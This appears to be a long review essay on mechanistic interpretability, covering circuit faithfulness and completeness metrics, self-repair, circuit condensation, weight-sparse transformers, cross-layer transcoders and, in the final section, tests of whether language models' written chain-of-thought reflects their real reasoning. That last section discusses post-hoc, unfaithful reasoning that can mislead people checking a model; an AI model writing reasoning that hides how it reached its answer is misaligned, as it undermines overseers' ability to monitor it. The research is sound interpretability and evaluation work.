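Here b is the full model's performance on the original inputs, b′ is its performance on the corrupted inputs (the same as ablating every connection), and m is its performance with only the circuit intact. Suppose performance is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. If the full model scores 0.8, the fully ablated model −0.6 and the circuit 0.66, normalized faithfulness is 1.26/1.4, or 0.9. The result can exceed 1 because some components lower performance, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model.

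### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It makes "Mary" the next word in the earlier example, where Mary and John go shopping and John gives someone a drink. Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John". "Name mover" heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

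Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word. The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46, or 13%, lower. The circuit therefore reached 87% of the full model's average, but Wang and colleagues did not subtract an ablated baseline, so this figure equals normalized faithfulness only if the fully ablated model's average logit difference is zero.

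They switched off all the name movers at once to check for redundant copies. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, and they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that push against the right name. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the fuller circuit did, so faithfulness gave no reason to include the backups.

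Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to deal with this problem. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. A complete circuit should keep behaving like the full model when a tester removes the same parts from both. Write F for average performance, M for the model and C for the circuit. For every set K of components in the circuit, the gap

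|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If the tester removes the one listed route, the circuit fails but the model carries on, so the gap is large.

Their other criterion, minimality, excludes components that do nothing. A component passes if removing it changes the circuit's performance, either with the rest of the circuit intact or after some set of other components is removed. This allows for redundancy in the same way as Halpern and Pearl's contingencies. For example, a backup head can pass because removing it can change performance once the main heads are gone.

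Together, these criteria correctly select all five cues as the circuit for the majority rule when all five are present. Any three cues form a perfectly faithful circuit. But if a tester removes one of those three from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has two cues left and outputs "no", while the model has four and outputs "yes". Only the circuit with all five cues is complete. It is also minimal, because removing any cue changes the output once two others are gone.

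Completeness is hard to check, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. So even this carefully studied circuit was far from complete. Every component passed the minimality test, but some changed performance by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

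### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2's backup heads came from training with dropout, which rewards a model for coping with the loss of units. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its scores for the next word. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the answer's score through this total. Its total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. If ablation also disrupts later layers, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was usually smaller.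 When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less.

These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer there that contributed 1 point would therefore appear to contribute about 0.3. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

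In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text across several models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the right word's score that is not lost when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

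Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing its scores, a language model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Self-repair is therefore not always evidence of redundancy, but it always makes ablation understate the component's contribution.

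Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit researchers can tolerate some understatement of components' effects, because they only need to identify which components are important. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects rarely changes which ones belong in the circuit.

This defense works best for concentrated mechanisms. Suppose a researcher keeps every component whose removal lowers the score by at least 0.1 points, and self-repair hides 70% of each effect. A component that contributes 2 points shows an effect of 0.6 and stays in the circuit. Ten components that contribute 0.2 points each show effects of 0.06, so the researcher discards all ten, although together they also contribute 2 points. The faithfulness test would reveal the omission, because it ablates all ten at once. The researcher would then have to lower the cutoff and report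 a larger circuit.

### Average faithfulness over circuit sizes

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so a single faithfulness score depends on where the researcher stops adding parts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing one size in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. It then measures normalized faithfulness at each of the ten sizes and plots it against size.

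The benchmark summarizes this curve with two metrics. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. CPR rewards finding the components that help the model do the task, while CMD is meant for finding all the components behind the model's behavior, including those that hurt performance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful components, because adding them to a circuit lowers its faithfulness.

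Both scores depend on concentration. Suppose each component adds a fixed amount to performance, none of the amounts is negative, and a method ranks them correctly. The faithfulness of a circuit is then the combined share of the components in it. If all components contribute equally, the curve is a straight line from 0 to 1 and the area under it is 1/2. If a few contribute most, the curve rises steeply at first and lies above that line. Economists draw the same kind of curve for income, and the Gini coefficient G is twice the area between the curve and the line. So

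CPR = (1 + G)/2

CMD = (1 − G)/2.

With perfect explanations, Edin and colleagues' two additive models would have CPRs of 0.625 (for the model with a Gini coefficient of 0.25) and 0.775 (for the model with a Gini coefficient of 0.55). The more concentrated model would score better, as it does on comprehensiveness for input words.

The curve reaches 1 as soon as the circuit is sufficient, so a redundant model can score as high as a concentrated one. If a tester adds five cues one at a time, CPR is 0.9 for the one-cue rule, 0.5 for majority and 0.1 for all-cues. It is also 0.9 for the any-cue rule, which relies on all five cues equally. CPR therefore favors models in which a few parts are enough, whether or not other parts could do the same job.

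In a large model, these differences can be small. CPR is 0.995 if 1% of the connections contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, and 0.95 if 10% contribute equally. This tenfold difference in circuit size changes the score by less than 0.05, partly because half of the range covers circuits containing more than half of the connections.

Real models are also far from additive. In an additive model, random rankings would have an average CMD of 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues report 0.74 or 0.75 for random rankings on every task. A method would score about 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing with half of the connections and everything with all of them. This suggests that information has to pass through chains of connections, and that keeping only a random half of the connections breaks too many of these chains.

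Hanna and colleagues found a clear case of such dependence. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, one method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. The other methods avoided this by highly ranking the connection between the input and the first block of neurons, on which much of the later computation depends.

The benchmark also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit, so each method's ranking of connections can be checked directly. The score is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Ranking connections by the exact effect of ablating each one alone scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, or that the effects of ablating connections one at a time poorly predict the effect of ablating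 several together.

### Unstable circuits

Even for a fixed circuit, the faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what activity to substitute, and at which word positions. They also decide whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

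When researchers ablate a head, the activity they substitute affects which heads count as part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's activity with its average over sentences containing three different names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, because every original sentence repeats a name. The heads that detect the repetition might then have seemed unnecessary, making the circuit look smaller. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. How concentrated a mechanism appears can therefore depend on the substituted activity as well as on the model.

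In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the words were and searched for circuits in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each search started from the whole model and removed connections with little measured effect. Three searches under each of five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits.

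The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, as if the models had specialized. But connections found only for one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When several routes can carry the same information, any one of them can be removed, so the search has to drop some and keep others, and small differences in the data can determine which remain. When Bayat Makou and colleagues applied their method to small models trained to use two different rules, it did detect the difference.

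They also found that many studies select particular connections for a circuit but, when testing it, keep every outgoing connection of any component involved. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A small circuit can therefore look sufficient because the test includes a much larger one.

Researchers also mean different things by a minimal circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality with a toy network. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six components:

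- v1 gives y
- v2 and v3 each give x
- v4 and v5 each give 1 if x and y differ
- v6 always gives 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components give 1. Most of the components cancel out, so the output always equals y.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
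| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

In the locally minimal example, removing v2 or v3 alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v1, which is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search that tries removing one component at a time guarantees only local minimality. A circuit can therefore pass every single-removal test and still be three times as large as necessary.

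Finding the smallest circuit would not solve the problem for a distributed mechanism. Under the majority rule with five cues present, any circuit of three cues is minimal in all four senses. A researcher who reports one of these circuits describes a sufficient part of the mechanism but makes the model look sparser than it is.

### Redundancy in trained models

How much this problem matters depends on how redundant trained models are. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. He switched off internal features, mostly from the same biological pathway, singly and in groups. He then divided each group's combined effect on later features by the sum of the separate effects. This ratio, which is 1.0 by definition for a single feature, was 0.74 for pairs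 and 0.59 for groups of three.

If two parts can replace each other, removing either one has no effect and removing both has a large one, so the ratio should be above 1. Kendiukhov nevertheless takes the falling ratio as evidence of deepening redundancy. A ratio below 1 would be expected from parts that depend on each other. If removing either part destroys the whole effect, removing both can do no more damage, and the ratio is 0.5. Combined effects exceeded the sum of the individual effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases involving groups of three. The experiment therefore found very little sign that features can replace each other, although they may still carry overlapping information that this ratio does not measure. It also tracked effects on later features, not on the model's final output.

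Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for backups more directly in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which studies how four language models distinguish living from nonliving causes. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". A circuit needed 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B to reach 85% faithfulness, and 7% to 13% in the other three models. Punzo and colleagues describe these circuits as larger and more distributed than those for indirect objects or capital cities, probably because the task combines several kinds of knowledge.

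But the circuits also had bottlenecks. Ablating only the 20 top-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model. No other tested set of 20 reduced it below 0.58. Many connections were needed to reproduce the behavior, but removing a few destroyed it, so the same mechanism would look distributed in a test that keeps parts and concentrated in a test that removes them.

Punzo and colleagues looked for a backup by deleting the whole circuit from each model and running the search again on what remained. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.001. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best result was still below 0.06. These results are good evidence against a compact backup that could take over the task.

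It is weaker evidence against redundancy in general. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup could be much larger and more diffuse, or could require different data or a different objective to find. The deleted connections also probably included the main route from the input to the first block of neurons, a route that ranked among the most important connections. Without it, later components that could replace one another might all fail for lack of information.

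### Comparing methods and choosing behaviors

CPR and CMD depend on concentration, but this may not matter in practice, because researchers designed these scores to compare methods on the same model and task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses CMD to compare attribution methods on Llama 3.1. A distributed mechanism in Llama would lower the best possible score equally for every method. Mueller and colleagues say their treatment of minimality is useful mainly for relative comparisons. In an additive model without negative contributions, the correct ranking still has the best score.

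This is a good defense of the benchmark as a way to rank methods, at least when contributions are additive. When there are redundant routes, the scores favor a method that lists one complete route before starting on the next. A method that alternates between two equally important routes reaches full faithfulness later, although its ranking better reflects their equal importance. The difference in score is small if each route is a tiny part of the model, but neither score tests completeness, so nothing offsets the advantage of finding one route quickly.

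Even if no one compares two models, the scores could also affect which mechanisms people trust. Behaviors with small circuits are easier to study, and researchers may count a behavior as understood only after finding a small circuit for it. Distributed mechanisms would then remain unexplained even if they were just as sound.

There is some evidence of this selection. Wang and colleagues chose the indirect object task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. Hanna and colleagues focused on simple tasks that GPT-2 small could do, and aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the model's connections and at least 85% of its performance. Hadad and colleagues cite a common convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. These choices also have good reasons behind them, since it makes little sense to look for the mechanism of an ability the model lacks, and a circuit containing most of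 the model explains very little.

Mueller and colleagues, however, included multiple-choice questions and school science questions in their benchmark because circuit researchers had rarely or never studied them. On Llama 3.1, the best CMD was 0.00 for arithmetic and 0.01 for indirect objects, the two familiar tasks. It was 0.09 for multiple-choice questions about colors, 0.11 for easy science questions and 0.18 for hard ones. More distributed mechanisms for the less familiar tasks could explain this pattern. But the circuit-finding methods may also be less accurate on those tasks, perhaps because researchers developed them on the familiar ones, and CMD cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

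Distributed mechanisms can sometimes be explained too. Nikankin and colleagues described thousands of neurons that contribute to ordinary arithmetic, and He and colleagues worked out how hundreds of neurons add numbers on a clock face. Punzo and colleagues published their large circuits as evidence that a mechanism for animacy exists. They declined to call any of them *the* circuit for animacy, mainly because the circuits often failed when both the sentences and the expected answers changed. Qwen's circuit, the smallest, also did badly when only the sentences changed, with 33% accuracy against 84% for the full model. Punzo and colleagues suggest that its small size may have made it more sensitive to new data.

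Without a record of failed searches, we cannot tell how often researchers looked for a small circuit, found none and moved on to another behavior. Published work does show that researchers choose tasks partly for their simplicity and set targets that small circuits meet more easily. The scores can no longer be defended as only comparing methods once circuit size becomes a reason to prefer one model over another, as it does when researchers change a model's weights to shrink its circuits.

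## Training models to have smaller circuits

Circuit researchers usually leave the model as it is and search for a small, faithful circuit inside it. Some now train the model until a small circuit is enough.

Searching for small circuits may produce a poor description of a distributed mechanism, but training a model to have small circuits can replace the mechanism. For example, a search for the smallest circuit in the film-review model that follows the majority rule may find only three of the five cues, but the model will still use all five. If the model is instead trained to give the same verdicts from the praise for the cast alone, its verdicts on reviews that praise everything will stay the same. But when a review praises only the cast, it will now output "yes" instead of "no".

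### Circuit Condensation

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) shrinks the circuit for one chosen behavior, such as picking the indirect object. The method treats a language model as a graph of connections between its input, attention heads, blocks of neurons and output. GPT-2 small has 2,041 connections, and the largest graph tested, Qwen3 4B's, has 43,993. As in Hanna and colleagues' tests, a closed connection carries activity from a corrupted prompt. Training changes only an adapter, a set of extra weights that adds 1 to 2% to the model's size.

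The method repeats four steps:

1. Rank: estimate how much closing each remaining connection would change the output.
2. Prune: close the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Heal: train the adapter so that the model reproduces its original next-word probabilities through the connections that are left.
4. Accept or restore: test the result on new examples. Task accuracy must stay within 5 percentage points of its starting level, both for the circuit alone and with every connection open. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, may rise by at most 5% on a separate set of texts. If a check fails, go back to the last accepted state and try a smaller cut.

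Healing trains an adapter to match the original model's output probabilities, because an adapter trained on the right answers could relearn the task through the remaining connections. Matching the probabilities makes this less likely, but it doesn't directly constrain how the model produces them.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviors on eight models. Condensed circuits were smaller than those from the strongest method for unchanged models in 30 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same loop without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. The average reduction was about 18-fold for identifying indirect objects and for continuing repeated sequences, but only 5.1-fold for verb agreement and 2.7-fold for completing Python function documentation. For the last two behaviors, the limit on perplexity often stopped pruning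 before task accuracy suffered.

A computer can test every subset of a small circuit's connections, which is impossible for a large circuit. A circuit of 13 connections, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Of the 19 circuits small enough for this test, 11 contained no smaller faithful subset. In the most redundant of the other eight, 3 of the 12 connections were faithful on their own.

Senthil Kumar also closed every pair of connections in 48 circuits. Every circuit, including those with only three connections, had pairs that interacted, so the connections in even a minimal circuit are not all independent causes. In 87% of the strong interactions, closing both connections did less damage than the sum of their separate effects, as happens under the all-cues rule.

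Condensation also made individual connections matter more. Senthil Kumar measured the share of connections whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. In the condensed circuits, the median share was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the behavior, and 100% in circuits with at most eight connections. In circuits of similar accuracy from the unchanged models, the median was 0%. A test that rewards large effects from single removals would therefore score the condensed circuits higher, even though they do the task no better.

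### Comparing the condensed circuit with the original model

On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit has 24 attention heads, while an equally accurate circuit from the unchanged model has 61. The larger circuit contains 25 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described, along with 36 that have no known role. The condensed circuit contains 17 of the 26 and only 7 others. It is easier to read but leaves out nine heads of the published mechanism, including three of the eight backup heads. Senthil Kumar presents it as a sufficient part of that mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

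On a median of 96.5% of test examples, the condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model did before this training. Their connections also already mattered in the original model. A circuit selected from that model typically contained all of them, compared with the 8% expected by chance.

Two models can share connections and still compute differently. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 heads of the indirect object circuit survived, but the name movers' contributions changed sign, and the model picked the right name only 17.7% of the time. Senthil Kumar's accuracy check would catch a failure this large, but it could miss a change of mechanism that doesn't change the answers.

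Another test measured how well a circuit could predict the original model's mistakes. The score is the chance that the circuit is less certain about a randomly chosen mistake than about a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Condensed circuits scored 0.894, better than circuits of the same size from the unchanged model (0.645) but worse than the unchanged model's circuits when those could be as large as they needed to be (0.981).

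Senthil Kumar tested the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name by replacing their signal with one from another prompt. If Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 is right, this should change the answer. It did so in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the circuit from the unchanged model and 64.5% in the full unchanged model. The condensed circuit therefore fits the account better than GPT-2 itself does. Part of the gap probably comes from ablating everything outside the circuit, since the circuit from the unchanged model also scores higher than the full model, and Senthil Kumar warns that circuit size may affect the comparison. Even so, a circuit that described GPT-2 exactly would change its answer as often as GPT-2 does.

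Condensation also has side effects. Perplexity rose by a median of 9% on WikiText-2, a standard set of articles not used in the acceptance checks. On another benchmark, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Three of the four model families also did worse on harder versions of the indirect object prompts.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A more radical approach is to make the model sparse during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections. The researchers say this discourages a model from spreading a concept over several channels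 or using more neurons than it needs. Training this way favors concentration in every behavior the model learns.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task well when every other part was fixed at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

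The quotation mark circuit is small enough to explain in full. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which the model uses to choose the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average. They tested long nested lists on the full model, before any pruning, and it failed to close them properly. This is strong evidence that the circuit captures something real about the model. It also shows that the model uses a shortcut, substituting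 the average density of brackets for the depth of the list. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, so sparsity did not create the bad rule.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models eased this tradeoff, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best dense ones.

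They therefore also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quotation mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, which steered the dense model toward a colon where a line break belonged, had a weaker effect. These are early results on a four-layer model.

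Other work suggests that the benefit depends on how a model becomes sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), however, found no such gain from pruning (removing weights from) image models that were already trained. At equal fidelity, the circuits of four pruned models included a larger share of the network's parts than the dense model's circuits did, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

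### Circuits that the pruning creates

Even in a sparse model, a circuit search can produce a circuit that the model does not use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, the value of a supposedly irrelevant part should be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its average.

In 2026, a researcher repeated the experiments with models trained on simple English stories and also found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. The circuits looked interpretable, but four further tests gave reasons to doubt them.

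One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a clause about a man with "is" and a clause about a woman with "when". No model would learn this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 parts. Choosing which parts to switch off is a kind of training, and it can create a behavior that the model never had.

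Another test compared attention in the full and pruned models. In the full model, a head attended from the end of the sentence back to the name. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over every word. The pruned circuit still gave the right answer without the step that finds the name, because the only signals left for the head to carry were ones that respond to names.

Individual parts also changed roles. In one pruned circuit, a part's activity at the end of the sentence indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model, its activity there did not depend on the first name.

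The last test is the most relevant to shortcuts. The prompts described one person doing something and a second person urging "him" or "her", meaning the first person. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun correctly, from the first name, or use a shortcut and choose the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target performance. Many of those 77 circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched. The pruning had replaced a sound mechanism with a shortcut, and the change did not show up in the score being optimized.

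The rescaling that accounts for some self-repair can add to the problem. Suppose a hundred parts each push weakly toward the right answer and pruning keeps five. Rescaling amplifies those five, so they appear to be enough. When the researcher held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. This made them more reliable on same-gender prompts in the larger model but less reliable in the smaller one.

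These experiments set pruned parts to zero instead of to their average, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. With averages, the "he" or "she" task needed around 100 parts. The results are evidence against judging circuits by size and task performance alone, but they do not show that weight-sparse training fails to simplify a model.

### Sparse substitutes that skip steps

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and train a sparse substitute for part of it. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a transcoder replaces a block of neurons with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed in one layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer, so if several layers build up the same feature, the explanation needs to list it only once.

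*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how cross-layer transcoders can hide intermediate steps. Its toy model takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them, so cutting the link between the layers breaks the model.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Its first layer had become a lookup table. Four features detected the four input combinations that make the output true, and four others detected a pair that matched. Using a separate transcoder for each layer recovered both steps.

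The training penalty explains the difference. It penalizes active features and, in some versions, the combined length of a feature's output vectors. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, that combined length is √4 = 2 times the length for one layer, whereas the penalty for four separate features would be 4 times as large. Extending an early feature therefore increases the penalty less than adding a later one, even when the real computation takes place in the later layer.

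Trained language models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers, while the contribution from separate transcoders grew steadily with depth.

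The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues a well-known software license with the word "sell". The separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also responded to such lists in other texts. Altering these features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its circuit looked like pure memorization. If the separate transcoders are right, the cross-layer transcoder's sparser circuit made a general mechanism look like memorization. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the separate transcoders could be showing steps that Gemma doesn't take.

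### Attribution after reinforcement learning

Some training appears to move models away from concentration. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of language models with about 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had learned from worked examples, and the other had received further training, which in three pairs was online reinforcement learning. This method rewards good solutions among those the model generates itself. The researchers estimated each connection's attribution on mathematics problems that both models in a pair solved.

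They report that reinforcement learning strengthened attributions on average and made them more diverse. They measure diversity with an entropy that describes how varied the attribution sizes are, not how evenly the connections share the total. If every connection had the same attribution, this entropy would be zero, while the entropy of the shares would be at its maximum.

The other measure, kurtosis, is closer to measuring concentration because it is high when a few connections have far larger attributions than the rest. It fell in 27 of the 30 comparisons for the three reinforcement learning pairs. For one model on one set of problems, it fell from 303 to 189. The further training in the fourth pair used better and worse answers collected in advance. Kurtosis fell there too, although the other measures showed no consistent change.

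Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own varied solutions has to strengthen routes it previously underused, and that the resulting redundancy may help it generalize. The models improved at mathematics, but this does not show that spreading the attribution caused the improvement.

Senthil Kumar found the opposite trend after ordinary training on correct answers. The effective number of connections sharing the attribution fell in 23 of 32 combinations, to a median of 76% of its starting value. It also fell in ten runs with GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods Zhang and colleagues compared. The tasks in those runs had one-word answers, and the rewards hardly varied between attempts, so the model had little to learn from. The two sets of results are too different to compare directly. But if Zhang and colleagues are right about redundancy, rewarding small circuits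 would work against one of the ways models get better at reasoning.

### Checking the model or replacing it

The best argument for small circuits is that people can verify them. A developer who deploys a condensed model does not need its circuit to match the original, because the circuit describes the model in use. The condensed model does depend on its circuit, as removal tests on the indirect-object task showed. Removing the circuit lowered median accuracy from 99% to 52%, about chance, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 98%.

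This defense covers only one behavior at a time, since condensing one behavior typically left the circuits for the other three no easier to find. Condensing also removes redundancy, which may have made the original model more robust.

The argument is much weaker for someone who wants to understand the original model. The experiment with two names shows that agreement on prompts from the same templates cannot rule out a new mechanism. Condensation has better safeguards, since it matches the original model's probabilities and checks its other abilities, but neither directly requires the model to keep using the same evidence as before.

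The limits on lost accuracy and ability protect some distributed mechanisms. When a behavior is hard to concentrate, the procedure stops early and returns a larger circuit. Senthil Kumar also trained the cuts and the adapter together, without the rounds of checking, and for 20 of 32 combinations, no setting tested gave a circuit that preserved both the task and the model's general ability. Choosing models by circuit size alone would remove the protection that the limits on accuracy and ability provide, and a model that had lost its backups or adopted a simpler rule would then look like an improvement.

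## Deleting steps from written reasoning

Researchers can run deletion tests on a model's written reasoning just by sending it text. They don't need access to its weights, as they would to retrain it to shrink its circuits, so they can test even commercial models whose weights are secret. Deletion tests have the same weakness as removing one part of a circuit at a time, because a step appears to do nothing if other steps could replace it.

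### Early tests and the role of accuracy

Lanham and colleagues ran four tests on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. The dots did not raise accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from extra computation. Rewording barely lowered accuracy, so the benefit also did not come from information hidden in the phrasing.

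Lanham and colleagues truncated chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. They cautioned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no independent knowledge of the model's real reasoning to check their results against.

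Later work often drops these cautions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the dots test to classify individual examples as faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful if it does not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that a whole line of research counts reasoning as faithful only if the answer changes.

Tasks differ partly because a model that can already do a task without written reasoning cannot score well on this test. On the easiest science questions, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so it must have given the same answer both ways at least 92% of the time, however it used its reasoning. On the algebra problems, it was right 28% of the time without reasoning and 43% with it, so its answers could change much more often.

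Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied the simplest version of the test, which counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Weak models could also score as unfaithful, because some of them favored one letter whatever the question. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the score by how often a model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The weak models then looked much less unfaithful. But accuracy now explained 74% of the variation in scores, up from 2.5%, with more accurate models counted as less faithful. The researchers therefore caution against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

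The correction probably produces some of this correlation. When four options are shuffled, a model that always knows the answer will pick the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its unfaithfulness score by four. The correction doesn't change the score of a model that always answers "A". The 74% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but the arithmetic limit on accurate models applies with or without the correction.

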